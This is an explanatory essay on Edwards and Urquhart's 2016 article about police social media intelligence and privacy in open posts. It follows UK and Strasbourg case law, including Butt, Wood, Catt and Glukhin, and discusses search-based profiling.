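# Lilian Edwards and Lachlan Urquhart on police social media intelligence and privacy

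## What is police social media intelligence, and what did Edwards and Urquhart ask about it?

Social media intelligence (SOCMINT) is information that police or security bodies gather from social media and use to investigate, predict or prevent crime and disorder. Its sources include tweets, public Facebook posts, YouTube videos and comments under newspaper articles. It is part of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws on any openly available source. British police began to use SOCMINT in earnest during the riots of August 2011. By then, few lawyers had asked whether people keep any privacy in posts they have left public.

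Lilian Edwards and Lachlan Urquhart took up that question in *Privacy in Public Spaces* (2016). Edwards was Professor of Internet Law at the University of Strathclyde when they wrote it, and Urquhart was a doctoral researcher at the University of Nottingham. They first posted the paper online in December 2015, and the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* published the peer-reviewed version in August 2016 (volume 24, issue 3, pages 279–310). This account follows the accepted manuscript, the version before typesetting. It describes UK law as it stood in late 2015.

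Edwards and Urquhart argued that people often do keep a "reasonable expectation of privacy" in open posts, a test UK courts use to decide whether the right to private life covers a piece of information. They argued this mainly because many users do not think of the place where they are posting as public, and because search engines and other automated tools can now assemble a person's scattered posts into something like a police file. They concluded that UK law, chiefly the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), gave open posts too little protection. They wanted the law to let police collect such posts, but only with proper authorisation.

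The subject was unusual at the time. In 2013 Edward Snowden had disclosed how American and British intelligence agencies intercepted private communications on a vast scale, and most of the privacy debate since then had concerned messages that people meant to keep secret. Edwards and Urquhart studied social media posts that police could read without intercepting them. They left aside the marketing companies that buy and mine the same posts, because police attention can lead to a person losing their liberty.

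### Open posts, closed posts and four classes of data

An open post is a social media communication that anyone can read, while a closed post is protected by a friends-only setting, password or encryption. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), the police inspectorate for England and Wales, made much the same distinction in *The rules of engagement* (2011), its review of the riots. It treated Twitter as open because anyone could read it over the internet. Access to a Facebook account depended on the holder's privacy settings. BlackBerry Messenger, a phone messaging service popular with young people at the time, was closed because only the intended recipients could read the messages.

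How the police get hold of a post matters too. An officer may simply read it, or trick someone into showing it, or break in by technical means. Edwards and Urquhart therefore sorted social media data into four classes, which an imaginary protest march can illustrate:

1. **Data about no identifiable person.** An analyst counts the posts that mention the march in each town and keeps only the totals. Edwards and Urquhart set this class aside for as long as the data stays anonymous, though they warned that data mining can often trace anonymous remarks back to a speaker.
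2. **Open and personal data.** A woman tweets under her own name that she will be marching on Saturday, and an officer reads the tweet. This is the article's main subject.
3. **Data that police obtain by deceptive, covert or misleading tactics.** The woman tells her Facebook friends where they will meet. An officer sees the post because she has accepted a friend request from a person he invented.
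4. **Closed data that police reach by technical means.** She sends one friend a direct message about the march, and the police intercept it.

The deception class includes both open and closed material. It covers an officer who posts provocative opinions he does not hold in order to draw public replies, and searches of a site whose owner has used the standard signal for excluding search engines.

People disagree about whether police should be free to monitor open posts like the woman's tweet, but hardly anyone argues that they should be free to intercept a direct message without legal authority. Edwards and Urquhart said people commonly assumed that open posts were "fair game" for surveillance, and they thought this explained why lawyers had debated the matter so little.

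### How Article 8 works

The paper's main legal test comes from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees respect for private life. The Human Rights Act 1998 brought the Convention into UK law, so people can rely on Article 8 in British courts as well as in the European Court of Human Rights. A court works through such a claim in two steps.

The first question is whether Article 8 applies at all. To decide this, English judges have considered whether the intrusion was serious enough and whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If Article 8 does not apply, the claim fails and the police do not have to justify the intrusion under it.

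If Article 8 does apply, the court asks whether the state can justify the interference. The police must have acted under legal rules that are published, clear and specific. They must also have had a legitimate aim, and the Convention's list of these is broad, including national security, public safety and the prevention of disorder or crime. Finally, the interference must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, so the police cannot justify a large intrusion by a small gain.

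Suppose the police copy the woman's tweet into a file about the march. If a court decides that she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the tweet, the police don't have to explain what the file was for. Otherwise, they must identify the rule that allowed the copying and show why preventing disorder required it. Edwards and Urquhart spend much of their effort on whether Article 8 applies, but establishing that it does would be a modest victory, because the police may well be able to justify the copying.

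### Why the police took it up

British police had been moving towards this sort of work since the 1990s. Under what criminologists call intelligence-led policing, a force keeps an up-to-date picture of who is committing crime and where, and uses it to disrupt networks and remove prolific offenders without waiting for the next crime report. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, published an influential report in 1993, and the police inspectorate published another in 1997. The National Intelligence Model followed in 1999 and became the forces' guide to collecting and using intelligence. Edwards and Urquhart connected these developments with a managerial style of policing that relies heavily on statistics and targets and treats crime as a risk to manage across a whole population. For forces run this way, they wrote, social media was "a useful and natural progression".

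Social media also made it easier to learn about a suspect's life, which had once taken enormous amounts of time and effort, because many people now published the details themselves. Edwards and Urquhart cited an estimate from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, that up to 95% of the intelligence gathered by intelligence agencies comes from open sources. That estimate concerns spies rather than police and includes much besides social media, so it is weak evidence about ordinary police forces. American police had gone further than British ones. In a 2012 survey by the data company LexisNexis, four out of five law enforcement professionals said they used social media in investigations.

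The riots changed the pace in Britain. On 4 August 2011 a police officer shot dead a man named Mark Duggan in Tottenham, north London. A protest two days later turned violent, and rioting and looting spread across the capital and then to other English cities. (Edwards and Urquhart attributed the start of the riots to anti-austerity protesters, which does not fit HMIC's account.)

According to HMIC, by the morning of 6 August the police had information from local people and open social media containing threats towards officers, but could not corroborate it. Under police procedure, information becomes "intelligence" only after someone has assessed it as reliable, so this material did not qualify, and the Metropolitan Police mobilised far too few officers for what followed.

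Once the disorder spread, police forces improvised ways to monitor social media. Some assigned the work to their press offices and others to their intelligence units, while elsewhere officers looked for posts on their own devices. One intelligence professional told HMIC that it was like searching the British Library for a page without an index. A Metropolitan Police officer remembered tweets arriving so fast that they dropped off the screen unread. Much of what the police did read was contradictory or false.

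Social media intelligence sometimes helped police prevent disorder. The BBC's *Riots thwarted by Blackberry and Twitter chat* (2011) reported that Lynne Owens, an assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, told MPs that officers had learned of possible trouble through Twitter and BlackBerry Messenger. After a message invited people to meet at Oxford Circus, smash up the shops and take what they liked, officers got there in time to confront 50 to 60 youths. Police said that such intelligence had helped them prevent attacks on the Olympic site as well as Oxford Street. But the acting commissioner, Tim Godwin, said that social networks could mislead as well as inform, and that he had considered asking the authorities to switch them off.

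The Metropolitan Police's 2012 review, *Four Days in August*, reported that the force's intelligence bureau assessed 1,554 information reports. Edwards and Urquhart relate that 337 of these concerned social networking sites and 249 concerned BlackBerry Messenger, or about 22% and 16%. Their manuscript gives 19% and 14%, which would fit a total of roughly 1,775, so one of the figures is probably a slip or comes from a different count. Either way, about a third or more of the reports involved social media or BlackBerry messages.

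Only some of that bears on open posts. BlackBerry Messenger was a closed system, and Edwards and Urquhart wrote that the police intercepted its messages, so these belong with the closed data that police obtain by technical means. It is also uncertain how much the rioters planned in the open. *Reading the Riots*, a study by the London School of Economics and *The Guardian*, found that people had used Facebook and Twitter less than BlackBerry Messenger during the riots, and had used Twitter more to organise the clean-up than to organise crime. The researchers David Omand, Jamie Bartlett and Carl Miller replied that the data could not prove this, because the study had collected its 2.6 million tweets by hashtag and someone arranging to loot a shop might well not use one. Their objection seems right, but it shows only that the study could have missed open planning, not that any took place.

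HMIC's main lesson was that the police needed better tools. It called for a central "all source" information hub, which would combine social media monitoring with police databases and reports from community contacts, and look for early signs of disorder. The Universities' Police Science Institute at Cardiff, whose advice HMIC had sought, suggested a "data-mining engine" to scan publicly available social media. HMIC also listed what existing software could do, such as gauge the mood of large numbers of messages and pick out the ringleaders in online conversations. It cautioned that the hub would not solve everything and would be no substitute for knowing local people.

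HMIC wrote that open social media should be, for police, "part of the street which they patrol". Much of the disagreement over open posts is about whether this comparison holds. A constable on patrol notices whoever happens to be there and forgets most of them, whereas some of the tools on HMIC's list could identify the people named across a large body of messages and store the results.

The London Olympics, less than a year after the riots, gave the authorities a chance to try again with more preparation. Prospect's *digital cops* (2012) called the Olympics the first social media Games and described the riots as a wake-up call for the police. According to *A Democratic Licence to Operate* (2015), the report of a surveillance review convened by RUSI, the effort produced 2,565 intelligence reports after analysis of 31 million items across 56,000 social media platforms, or one report for about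 every 12,000 items. Even if each report had drawn on a hundred separate items, more than 99% of the material would not have contributed to any report. Monitoring on this scale mostly takes in the words of people who turn out to be of no interest to the police, and any loss of privacy falls largely on them.

The Metropolitan Police set up an open-source intelligence unit in 2013. In 2015 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on open material, cautioning that such material might be inaccurate and needed corroboration. Police use of social media intelligence remained patchy. *Managing Threats Project Report*, which drew on interviews with British police who dealt with domestic extremism and disorder, described social media work in that field as recent and still emerging, with a growing emphasis on open-source intelligence.

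Bartlett, Miller and colleagues (2013) encouraged the police to use social media intelligence in *Policing in an Information Age*, a report for the think tank Demos. They thought social media could supply "powerful, recent and possibly decisive intelligence", but feared that careless collection would badly damage public trust. They proposed a legal framework built on legitimacy, accountability and proportionality. As Edwards and Urquhart read it, the framework assumed that people who leave a post public usually have no reasonable expectation of privacy in it.

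## Can a post that anyone can read still be private?

The simplest answer is no. Someone who doesn't want strangers to read a post can lock the account or send a direct message instead, and someone who does neither has allowed anyone to read it, including the police. The think tank Demos took roughly this view in *Policing in an Information Age*, and Jamie Bartlett and Louis Reynolds kept that view when they updated the legal analysis in 2015.

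According to Edwards and Urquhart, Demos used two tests from the American commentator Susan Brenner to decide whether a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy in a post. The tests are whether the person thinks the post is private and whether society accepts that belief as objectively reasonable.

Demos applied these tests more strictly than their wording suggests. For the first, it required an "explicit effort" to keep third parties out, such as restricting an account to friends, setting a password or adding an instruction for search engines to stay away. For the second, it treated a post as open if the user understood that others were likely to share and use it, and if nothing in the site's terms made it private. Since almost every site's terms allow the company to share what users post, few publicly visible posts could pass. Demos also argued that if a site offers an application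 programming interface (API), which supplies posts to outside software, its users should expect outsiders to collect their posts.

There is a good practical argument for basing the rule on privacy settings. An officer can see whether a post is open but not what its author had in mind, so police can follow such a rule and users can plan around it.

Yet Demos thought that people might keep a reasonable expectation of privacy on a Facebook page for a school hobby club or a local choir, even if the page was technically open. This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of its position, because the choir has made no effort to exclude anyone. Demos seems to have accepted that what people use a page for can matter as well as who can read it.

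### Did users choose to be public?

Edwards and Urquhart's main objection was that people often have little choice about being public on social media. They thought it was not credible that accepting a site's standard terms could remove a user's expectation of privacy. Under data protection law, consent has to be free, specific and informed. Clicking "I agree" meets none of these conditions when the terms sit behind an obscure link, in legal language too long and dense for a normal person to read. Users also can't shop around, because almost every mass-audience platform offers the same kind of take-it-or-leave-it contract.

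Besides, that contract is between the user and the platform. If a woman tweets that she will be marching on Saturday, Twitter's terms may allow the company to sell her tweet to advertisers. But the police are not a party to those terms, so it is hard to see how the terms could settle what privacy she may expect from the police.

This seems right, but it weakens Demos's case less than it might appear to. Nobody needs to read Twitter's terms to know that strangers can read a tweet. The terms are poor evidence of what users understand, and the API is worse, since ordinary users don't use it. But Demos could still argue, without citing either, that everyone knows how Twitter works, so the woman knew her tweet was public. Edwards and Urquhart therefore needed to show that people often don't know how Twitter works.

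Part of their evidence was about privacy settings, which differ between platforms and, within a platform, between posts, comments, photos, groups and lists of friends. Companies keep changing these settings, and have a commercial reason to make as much as possible public, because this brings a larger audience and more data for marketing. In 2011 Michelle Madejski, Maritza Johnson and Steven Bellovin published a small study of the Facebook settings of 65 university students. All 65 had some settings wrong and were showing personal data to people they had not meant to share it with.

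If the 65 students had been a random sample of Facebook users, we could conclude that the share of users with no mistakes was very probably below 5%. But university students don't represent Facebook users in general, let alone people who use Twitter or YouTube, and the settings have changed since 2011. Also, a student who exposed one photo album by accident may have meant to publish everything else, and showing something to a friend of a friend is different from showing it to the world. The study gives police a reason not to assume that people left every open post open on purpose, but it does not show that most open posts, or even many, were accidents.

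Edwards and Urquhart have a stronger argument about posts that the person concerned never made. Someone can tag a photo with the name of a person who has no Facebook account, and who therefore gets no notice and cannot remove the tag. A hacker or a former partner can copy a locked post and paste it somewhere open. Demos's argument depends on the user's decision to publish, and in these cases the person did not make that decision. This objection is hard to answer. The problem must also be common, because an officer who searches for a name will find other people's posts about that person mixed in with the person's own.

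Posts can also reveal more than people put in them. A list of someone's friends is among the most useful things an intelligence officer can get from a profile, and Edwards and Urquhart wrote that Facebook users had until recently been unable to hide theirs from the public and still found it very hard. They added that Twitter revealed the location of tweets by default. The Twitter policy they quoted, from November 2014, only weakly supports this, because it says only that the company's default was almost always to make information public. Still, the woman who tweets about the march may well want everyone to know her opinion but not who her friends are.

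### Who people think is reading

Edwards and Urquhart thought that the argument from choice was weakest for young people. They relied on danah boyd, an American researcher who spent about a decade studying teenagers' lives online before publishing *It's Complicated* in 2014. In boyd's account, teenagers need to socialise to work out who they are, but they have lost many of their old meeting places, such as shopping malls and each other's houses, as parents supervise them more closely. So they meet online instead, often in the open because they want to meet other teenagers, including ones they don't know yet. They imagine those teenagers as their audience and forget that parents and teachers, let alone the police, can read the posts too.

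Some teenagers do protect themselves, using private references that only their friends will understand instead of privacy settings. This practice, known as "social steganography", complicates the argument for both sides. A teenager who writes in code evidently suspects that outsiders are looking, so boyd's teenagers cannot all have forgotten about them. But writing in code is also an effort to keep outsiders out, so it might pass the first of Demos's tests. Demos was willing to count the instruction for search engines to stay away, even though it does not physically stop anyone, and it is not obvious why a code should count for less.

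The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had put forward a more general version of the idea in 2004, arguing that what people expect depends on the context in which they disclose something. Patients tell doctors things they would not say if advertisers, parents or the police were listening. Edwards and Urquhart worried that police would take posts out of context, misunderstand them and feed them into profiles that could follow people for years. They cited people who had not meant what they posted, including Paul Chambers, who was prosecuted for a tweet about blowing up Doncaster airport.

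Nissenbaum's theory fits the choir page and the teenagers' banter better than the tweet about the march. A woman who tweets publicly under her own name has chosen a context in which strangers read what she writes. To defend her privacy, a supporter of the theory would have to distinguish an officer who reads the tweet, as any stranger might, from one who copies it into a file on her, which strangers do not usually do.

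In *Is social media intelligence private?*, Søe and Rønn (2019) made a moral argument that relies less on what users have in mind. They argued that people have an interest in privacy in public spaces, including online ones, and that systematic surveillance of social media by security authorities could have a chilling effect, deterring people from saying things they are entitled to say. If the police announced that they would store every tweet, nobody could reasonably expect anything else, and a judge who looked only at expectations would find nothing left to protect, but people would still have the same interest in privacy. Søe and Rønn presented the chilling effect as a possibility, and how many people actually hold back is a factual question.

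### Privacy in public places

Well before the rise of police social media intelligence, judges had accepted that people can have some privacy in public. In *von Hannover v Germany* (2004), Princess Caroline of Monaco complained to the European Court of Human Rights about press photographs of her shopping and walking. The court decided that the pictures contributed nothing to a debate of public interest and that she had a legitimate expectation of privacy while effectively off duty. In *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003), television programmes had shown footage of a mentally ill man's suicide attempt in a public place. The court held that the UK had failed to protect his private life.

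So the fact that anyone could have seen something does not by itself defeat a claim to privacy. But in both cases the pictures reached far more people than had been there at the time, whereas an officer who reads a tweet adds only one reader. Edwards and Urquhart acknowledged this difficulty. As the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops had pointed out, the main Strasbourg cases concerned storing or publishing information and leave open whether merely looking at it interferes with private life.

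In *JR38* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled against a boy who had taken part in serious rioting in Derry when he was 14, and whose picture the police had released to identify those involved. Edwards and Urquhart were most interested in the opinion of Lord Kerr, who thought that Article 8 did apply because of the boy's age and the effect that publication might have on him, but found that the police had been justified. Lord Kerr considered many contextual factors rather than relying only on whether the boy had a reasonable expectation of privacy. A judge who reasoned this way could also consider a social media user's mistake about who was reading their posts.

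But Lord Kerr was in the minority on this point. The Court of Appeal judges Etherton, Sharp and Irwin (2019) explained in *R (Butt) -v- SSHD* that the majority held Article 8 did not apply, because taking part in a public riot was not an aspect of the boy's private life. Lord Toulson, for the majority, asked what a reasonable person in the boy's position would expect given all the circumstances, including who the person is, what they were doing and where, and the purpose of the intrusion. Lord Clarke added that the court was not concerned with what the person had actually expected.

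This makes Edwards and Urquhart's case harder, because they have to show that a reasonable user, faced with the same settings and defaults, could wrongly believe they were among friends, not just that many users do. The study of the 65 students is more useful here than it first seemed, because it is hard to call a mistake unreasonable if everyone makes it. Age counts too, so boyd's teenagers may have a better claim than adults, though the boy in Derry was 14 and his claim still failed.

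### The case of Salman Butt

British judges dealt with social media more directly in 2019. Salman Butt was the editor-in-chief of Islam21C, a website about Islamic beliefs, and often spoke at universities. In September 2015 a government press release named him as one of six speakers on record as expressing views contrary to British values. He denied that his views were extremist. The information came from the Extremism Analysis Unit, a Home Office research team with no police powers. The unit had come across him in digests of campus events compiled by Student Rights, an organisation set up by a think tank. After the press release, Butt's MP asked what evidence there was against him, and the unit searched Facebook, Twitter, Google and Islam21C for some.

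Butt argued that the unit had breached Article 8 by collecting, keeping and sharing this material. Etherton and colleagues disagreed. They remarked that he was claiming privacy for the same views he claimed a right to spread among students, and concluded that he could not reasonably have expected privacy in them.

Butt also relied on an earlier Supreme Court case, *Catt*, in which Lord Sumption had said that the state interferes with private life when it systematically collects and stores even public information about someone. The Court of Appeal read this narrowly. It held that Article 8 covers public information only if the authorities have systematically collected and stored it and the person had a legitimate expectation of privacy in it. Butt met neither condition. The unit held only "scant material" about him, too little to count as a systematic record, and he could not expect privacy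 in views he had expressed publicly and wanted to go on promoting. The judges also rejected his claim under RIPA that the unit had carried out directed surveillance, meaning covert surveillance for a specific investigation, because they held that its searches were neither surveillance nor covert. They added that even if they were wrong about Article 8, any interference was modest and the government had justified it.

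The judgment does not answer Edwards and Urquhart's point about people who misjudge their audience, because Butt understood his. He wanted people to read and adopt his views, as the judges repeatedly emphasized. The case arguably has little to do with a teenager joking with friends, or a person someone else has tagged in a photo. The judges saw only a thin file, so it is also uncertain how they would have reacted to one containing years of someone's posts.

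Even so, the reasoning probably covers many of the people police are likely to watch. Officers trying to prevent disorder take an interest in organisers and campaigners, who usually want to be heard. A woman who tweets about Saturday's march may be hoping that others will come. If so, her position looks rather like Butt's, and her claim to privacy is weak even if she has never broken the law.

The part of the judgment about justification raises a further problem. Etherton and colleagues said there that Butt, as an experienced speaker, could reasonably have been expected to know that the government was likely to monitor people like him. They were discussing whether he could have foreseen the monitoring and asked to see his data, not whether Article 8 applied. But if judges used the same reasoning to decide whether Article 8 applied, people could reasonably expect less privacy as the state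 monitored them more.

Butt won on a separate point about the government's guidance to universities, then sought leave to appeal to the Supreme Court on the use of his data, as Stanford (2019) reported in *Case comment*. In July 2020 he applied to the European Court of Human Rights (application 32946/20). That October, in its notice of the case, *Butt v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the court asked the parties whether there had been an interference with his private life and, if so, whether it was justified. The campaign group Privacy International explains in *Salman Butt v the United Kingdom* that it intervened in March 2021. It argued that authorities who process people's posts for law enforcement or national security go beyond what those people expect. This is an advocate's claim, and a good survey of what users expect of the police would be better evidence.

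Searches have found no outcome for the case. The European Court of Human Rights' profile *The United Kingdom* (2026), updated that April, does not list it as decided or pending, but the profile covers only a selection of cases.

### Data "manifestly made public"

A similar question arises in data protection law. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the UK implemented through the Data Protection Act 1998, gave extra protection to sensitive data about matters such as health, race, sexuality and political opinions. Organisations normally needed a person's explicit consent to use such data, but one exception was for data "manifestly made public by the data subject" (the person the data describe).

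Edwards and Urquhart conceded that this exception might support the police, who were in any case exempt from much of data protection law. But they suggested that people who had lost control of their settings might not have made their data public "manifestly". The wording also matters when a friend's post reveals that someone is ill, because the person who is ill has not made that information public.

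The exception in the 1998 Act covered information made public through steps the person had deliberately taken. Etherton and colleagues thought Butt clearly fell within it, since he wanted to "publicise and proselytise" his political views. They therefore thought these views needed less protection than such data usually get. For people unlike Butt, the word "deliberately" may be more helpful than the Article 8 test, because it focuses on what they meant to do.

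The EU Court of Justice later came close to Edwards and Urquhart's reading in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's use of data from other websites and apps. The court held that people who enter information on a site or click buttons such as "like" and "share" manifestly make the resulting data public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to let an unlimited number of people see it. A default setting that the user never understood would not meet that standard. The case was about a company, not the police. The court also decided it after the UK had left the EU, so British judges may consider it but do not have to follow it.

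## Do search engines and automated profiling turn public posts into a police file?

The European Court of Human Rights has long held that a state file on someone can affect their private life even if everything in it is public. Edwards and Urquhart's most original argument was that search engines had made this rule easy to get around, because police who can call up a file's worth of information whenever they like don't need to keep a file.

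### The rule about files

The rule comes from *Rotaru v Romania* (2000), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that even public information can concern someone's private life once the authorities have "systematically collected and stored" it in their files. Romania's intelligence service held information about a man's studies, political activities and criminal record, some of it more than fifty years old. The court rejected the government's argument that this information concerned his public life, and that he had given up the anonymity of private life by going into politics and publishing pamphlets.

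The court applied the rule again in *Segerstedt-Wiberg v Sweden* (2006). The Dutch legal scholar Jan-Jaap Oerlemans recounts in *Investigating cybercrime* (2017) that the Swedish security police had watched people's public activities and gathered newspaper articles and official decisions about them. One man's file contained a list of people at a spring meeting of the Gothenburg Handball League. The court let the police keep a record of bomb threats against one applicant, but saw no good reason for them to still hold a note that another had attended a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967.

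To make these files, someone had to go to the meetings and clip the newspapers. In computer science terms, Edwards and Urquhart wrote, a file is structured data, arranged so that it can be queried, while a name in an old newspaper is unstructured and was once very hard to find again. As long as that was true, a rule about files protected people fairly well, because police without a file could learn little from the scattered material.

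### A file on demand

Edwards and Urquhart argued that automated search had removed this protection. Suppose the imaginary woman who tweeted that she would be marching on Saturday has also, over ten years, complained about her epilepsy clinic under a local newspaper article and reviewed a café next door to her office. A friend has also tagged her in a photo of a vigil. Before search engines, an officer would have had to know where to look for all of this. Now the officer types in her name and within minutes learns where she works, that she probably has epilepsy, who she protests with and where she will be on Saturday.

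Each of these facts was already public, but nobody had put them together. After the officer closes the browser, the police have no file, but they know much of what one would have told them.

Edwards and Urquhart called the open internet "a dossier waiting to happen". They wrote that police could go further than Google, with tools designed to predict what people might do. They described RIOT, a system from the defence company Raytheon that followed a person across several social networks using check-ins and photo location data.

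Their main legal support was the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the "right to be forgotten" case. The court observed that searching for a person's name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of the information about that person online. This overview may cover a vast number of aspects of their private life that would have been impossible or very difficult to connect without the search engine. The court had therefore accepted that linking public facts can harm privacy beyond the harm of publishing them. Its description fits what happened to the woman.

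But the case was about a company that ran a search engine, not police who used one, and the court applied EU law rather than the European Convention. Edwards and Urquhart acknowledged that the EU court might have no jurisdiction over national police surveillance, but thought its view of modern search was still relevant. They were right, since a search brings the same facts together whoever runs it. That doesn't settle whether a police search interferes with rights under Article 8.

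### Does looking count?

Koops thought the Strasbourg cases left open the situation of an officer who only looks at posts and then closes the browser. Oerlemans read the cases similarly. In his account, the court asks whether the authorities gathered the information systematically and whether they stored it in a police system, but it has not clearly distinguished storing data from other ways of processing it.

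Edwards and Urquhart went further than the Strasbourg judgments they relied on, none of which established that a search interferes with private life when the police keep nothing.

Koops (2013), in *Police investigations in Internet open sources*, concluded that police often interfere with privacy when they use technology to investigate open sources, and that they need a clear basis in statute, so he was not really an opponent of Edwards and Urquhart. Oerlemans added that EU data protection law applies earlier than Article 8, even when an officer simply looks up a suspect on Google. He also quoted *Uzun v Germany* (2010), a case about police who tracked a man's movements by GPS, in which the Strasbourg court said that it considers whether there has been "compilation of data on a particular individual". A name search does this, so the case may be the best support for Edwards and Urquhart in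 the Strasbourg case law, although the German police had also stored what they collected.

Edwards and Urquhart's argument works better if the interference begins when an officer searches for someone. If a searchable internet were itself an interference, the police would be interfering with everyone's private life all the time, including people they had never heard of.

The loophole is also narrower than it first appears. An officer who finds something useful will usually write it down or take a screenshot, and once the police store information, the *Rotaru* rule may apply. The loophole therefore mainly covers searches that turned up nothing worth keeping. But someone an officer has only looked up can't find out as the Swedish applicants did, by asking to see their police file, because there is no file.

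### The appeal in *Wood*

Edwards and Urquhart thought English judges were reluctant to extend privacy in public places. Their main police example was *Wood v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*. Wood was a media co-ordinator for the Campaign Against Arms Trade. In 2005 he attended the annual general meeting of Reed Elsevier, whose subsidiary organised arms fairs, and a police photographer took pictures of him as he left. In 2008 the High Court found no interference with his private life. The judge thought a known activist at such a meeting could expect little privacy, and noted that the police were not keeping the pictures as part of a dossier on Wood.

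The manuscript cites only this ruling, but the Court of Appeal had reversed it in May 2009, more than six years before Edwards and Urquhart posted their paper. According to *Privacy and the Police* (2009), a post on the information law blog Panopticon, the appeal judges agreed that Article 8 applied. Taking a photograph in a public place was not enough by itself, but the state had taken these pictures without explaining why, in a way that implied it would keep and use them.

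The judges split two to one only on whether the police could justify what they had done. Lord Collins and Lord Justice Dyson thought the police could keep the pictures for only a few days. After that, according to the barristers' chambers 5RB in *Wood v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis (CA)*, it was clear that Wood had committed no offence at the meeting, and the police had no reasonable basis for fearing he would commit one later. Lord Justice Laws disagreed, partly because the police had not put Wood's picture on a searchable database.

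The reversal helps Edwards and Urquhart. The High Court had treated the absence of a dossier as a reason to think Article 8 did not apply, but the Court of Appeal applied it to a few photographs. Even the dissent helps them, because Laws evidently thought a searchable database would have made the intrusion worse. But the police had kept the pictures, so the appeal does not settle whether a search alone is enough for Article 8 to apply.

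### Did the European courts lead?

Edwards and Urquhart saw little sign that Parliament would protect open posts. They thought judges might do so instead, "probably not of the UK but more likely of Strasbourg or Brussels". *Wood* suggests they were too pessimistic about the UK. Two later Strasbourg judgments partly support the rest of their prediction.

John Catt, a peace campaigner, had attended demonstrations against an arms manufacturer. The police had arrested him twice, but he had no convictions. In 2010 he asked the police what they held about him, and they disclosed 66 records from what became known as the "Extremism Database". Thirteen of them concerned unrelated events, including trade union conferences. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because it considered the intrusion minor, since the basic facts were already public.

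The Strasbourg court ruled in his favour in January 2019. The Australian Human Rights Law Centre reports in *European Court of Human Rights holds UK's "Extremism Database" falls foul* that the court accepted the police had a pressing need to collect the information, but not to keep it as they had. They could hold it for at least six years and perhaps indefinitely, although it revealed his political opinions and nobody considered him dangerous. The government argued that reviewing and deleting the entries would be too much work. The court replied that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as an excuse for not editing it.

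*Catt* fits the prediction, since the European Court of Human Rights protected public information after the UK Supreme Court had declined to. But the ruling limits how long police may keep information more than what they may gather. It might even encourage police to use the loophole, because if they search afresh each time, they have no old entries to review or delete.

Open posts played a larger part in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel, then printed and stored screenshots. Although nothing in the posts identified him, police had his name and address in under two days. A week after the protest they arrested him at an underground station. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about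 283 euros) for failing to give notice of his demonstration.

On the collection of posts, the Strasbourg court repeated that the authorities interfere with people's private lives when they collect and store data about them, even if the data concerns only their public activities. It listed the Telegram screenshots among the things the police had done, but found only that the processing of Glukhin's data as a whole was an interference, so it is unclear whether the screenshots alone would have been one. Russia had not disputed the interference, so the court heard no argument against it.

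The European Court of Human Rights was much more definite about facial recognition. Because Russia offered no other explanation, the court accepted that the police had used this technology to identify Glukhin from the posts and later to find him on the underground. It called the technology "highly intrusive" and held that using it against a peaceful protester over a minor offence could not be "necessary in a democratic society", which was why Russia lost under Article 8. But the court ruled only on Glukhin's own case. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, criticised it for not considering whether facial recognition is inherently incompatible with the right to private life.

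British police who save screenshots without using facial recognition could therefore argue that *Glukhin* does not condemn what they do. Yet of all these cases, the part of *Glukhin* about facial recognition may come closest to Edwards and Urquhart's argument. The software used photographs to connect a public post to other information about the person, roughly as a name search does with text. The analogy is imperfect because the law gives special protection to biometric data but not to names.

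The judgment also bears on Salman Butt's case, in which the Court of Appeal had held that public information is protected only if the person has a legitimate expectation of privacy. The Strasbourg judges called a person's reasonable expectations a significant factor but "not necessarily conclusive", which is hard to reconcile with making them a strict requirement.

The prediction was about half right. The European Court of Human Rights did go further than the UK Supreme Court in protecting privacy in public information, but in cases about stored records and facial recognition. Neither *Catt* nor *Glukhin* settles whether a search by itself interferes with private life.

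### The comparison with the Stasi

Edwards and Urquhart compared the Metropolitan Police with the Stasi, the East German secret police, to show how much difference automation had made. They gave the Stasi about 100,000 staff and 500,000 informants for a population of 16 to 19 million, and calculated "c. 35" people for each agent, though their figures work out to 27 to 32. For London, they divided 8 million people by the 17 staff of the police's open-source intelligence unit, which comes to 470,588 each. Accounts differ on which police unit had the 17 staff.

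Going by these numbers alone, Londoners seem to have been watched far less closely than East Germans, since each officer had so many more people to cover. The numbers are alarming only if software made up the difference, which would have meant each officer doing the work of roughly 15,000 to 18,000 Stasi agents. That might be plausible for looking up a name, because a search takes seconds and the Stasi needed weeks. But the 17 officers still had to read what they found, and they couldn't learn much about people who posted nothing, whereas an informer could.

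The comparison shows that a small staff no longer limits police to looking into a few people's lives. But it would count even a single officer with a laptop as watching 8 million people, so it does not measure how many people the unit looked up or what it kept.

### Bad profiles

A profile can also be wrong. People are less inhibited online, and besides remarks like Paul Chambers's tweet about the airport, Edwards and Urquhart gave the example of the word "rape", which might not refer to a sexual offence on a gaming or hacker site. They feared that automated profiling would turn such remarks into bad data, which would lead to bad arrests and perhaps even bad convictions. They described EMOTIVE, an experimental British system that could scan up to 2,000 tweets a second, too many for anyone to check which were jokes. It rated them for eight emotions to spot unrest or threats to public safety.

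They also warned that collections of tweets tend to leave out poor people, those who have difficulty reading and writing, and those who avoid technology. This matters most when police use posts to judge the mood of a town, because the people who tweet may not resemble those who don't. For someone whose joke an officer has taken seriously, the greater danger is that the software misreads a post or attributes it to the wrong person.

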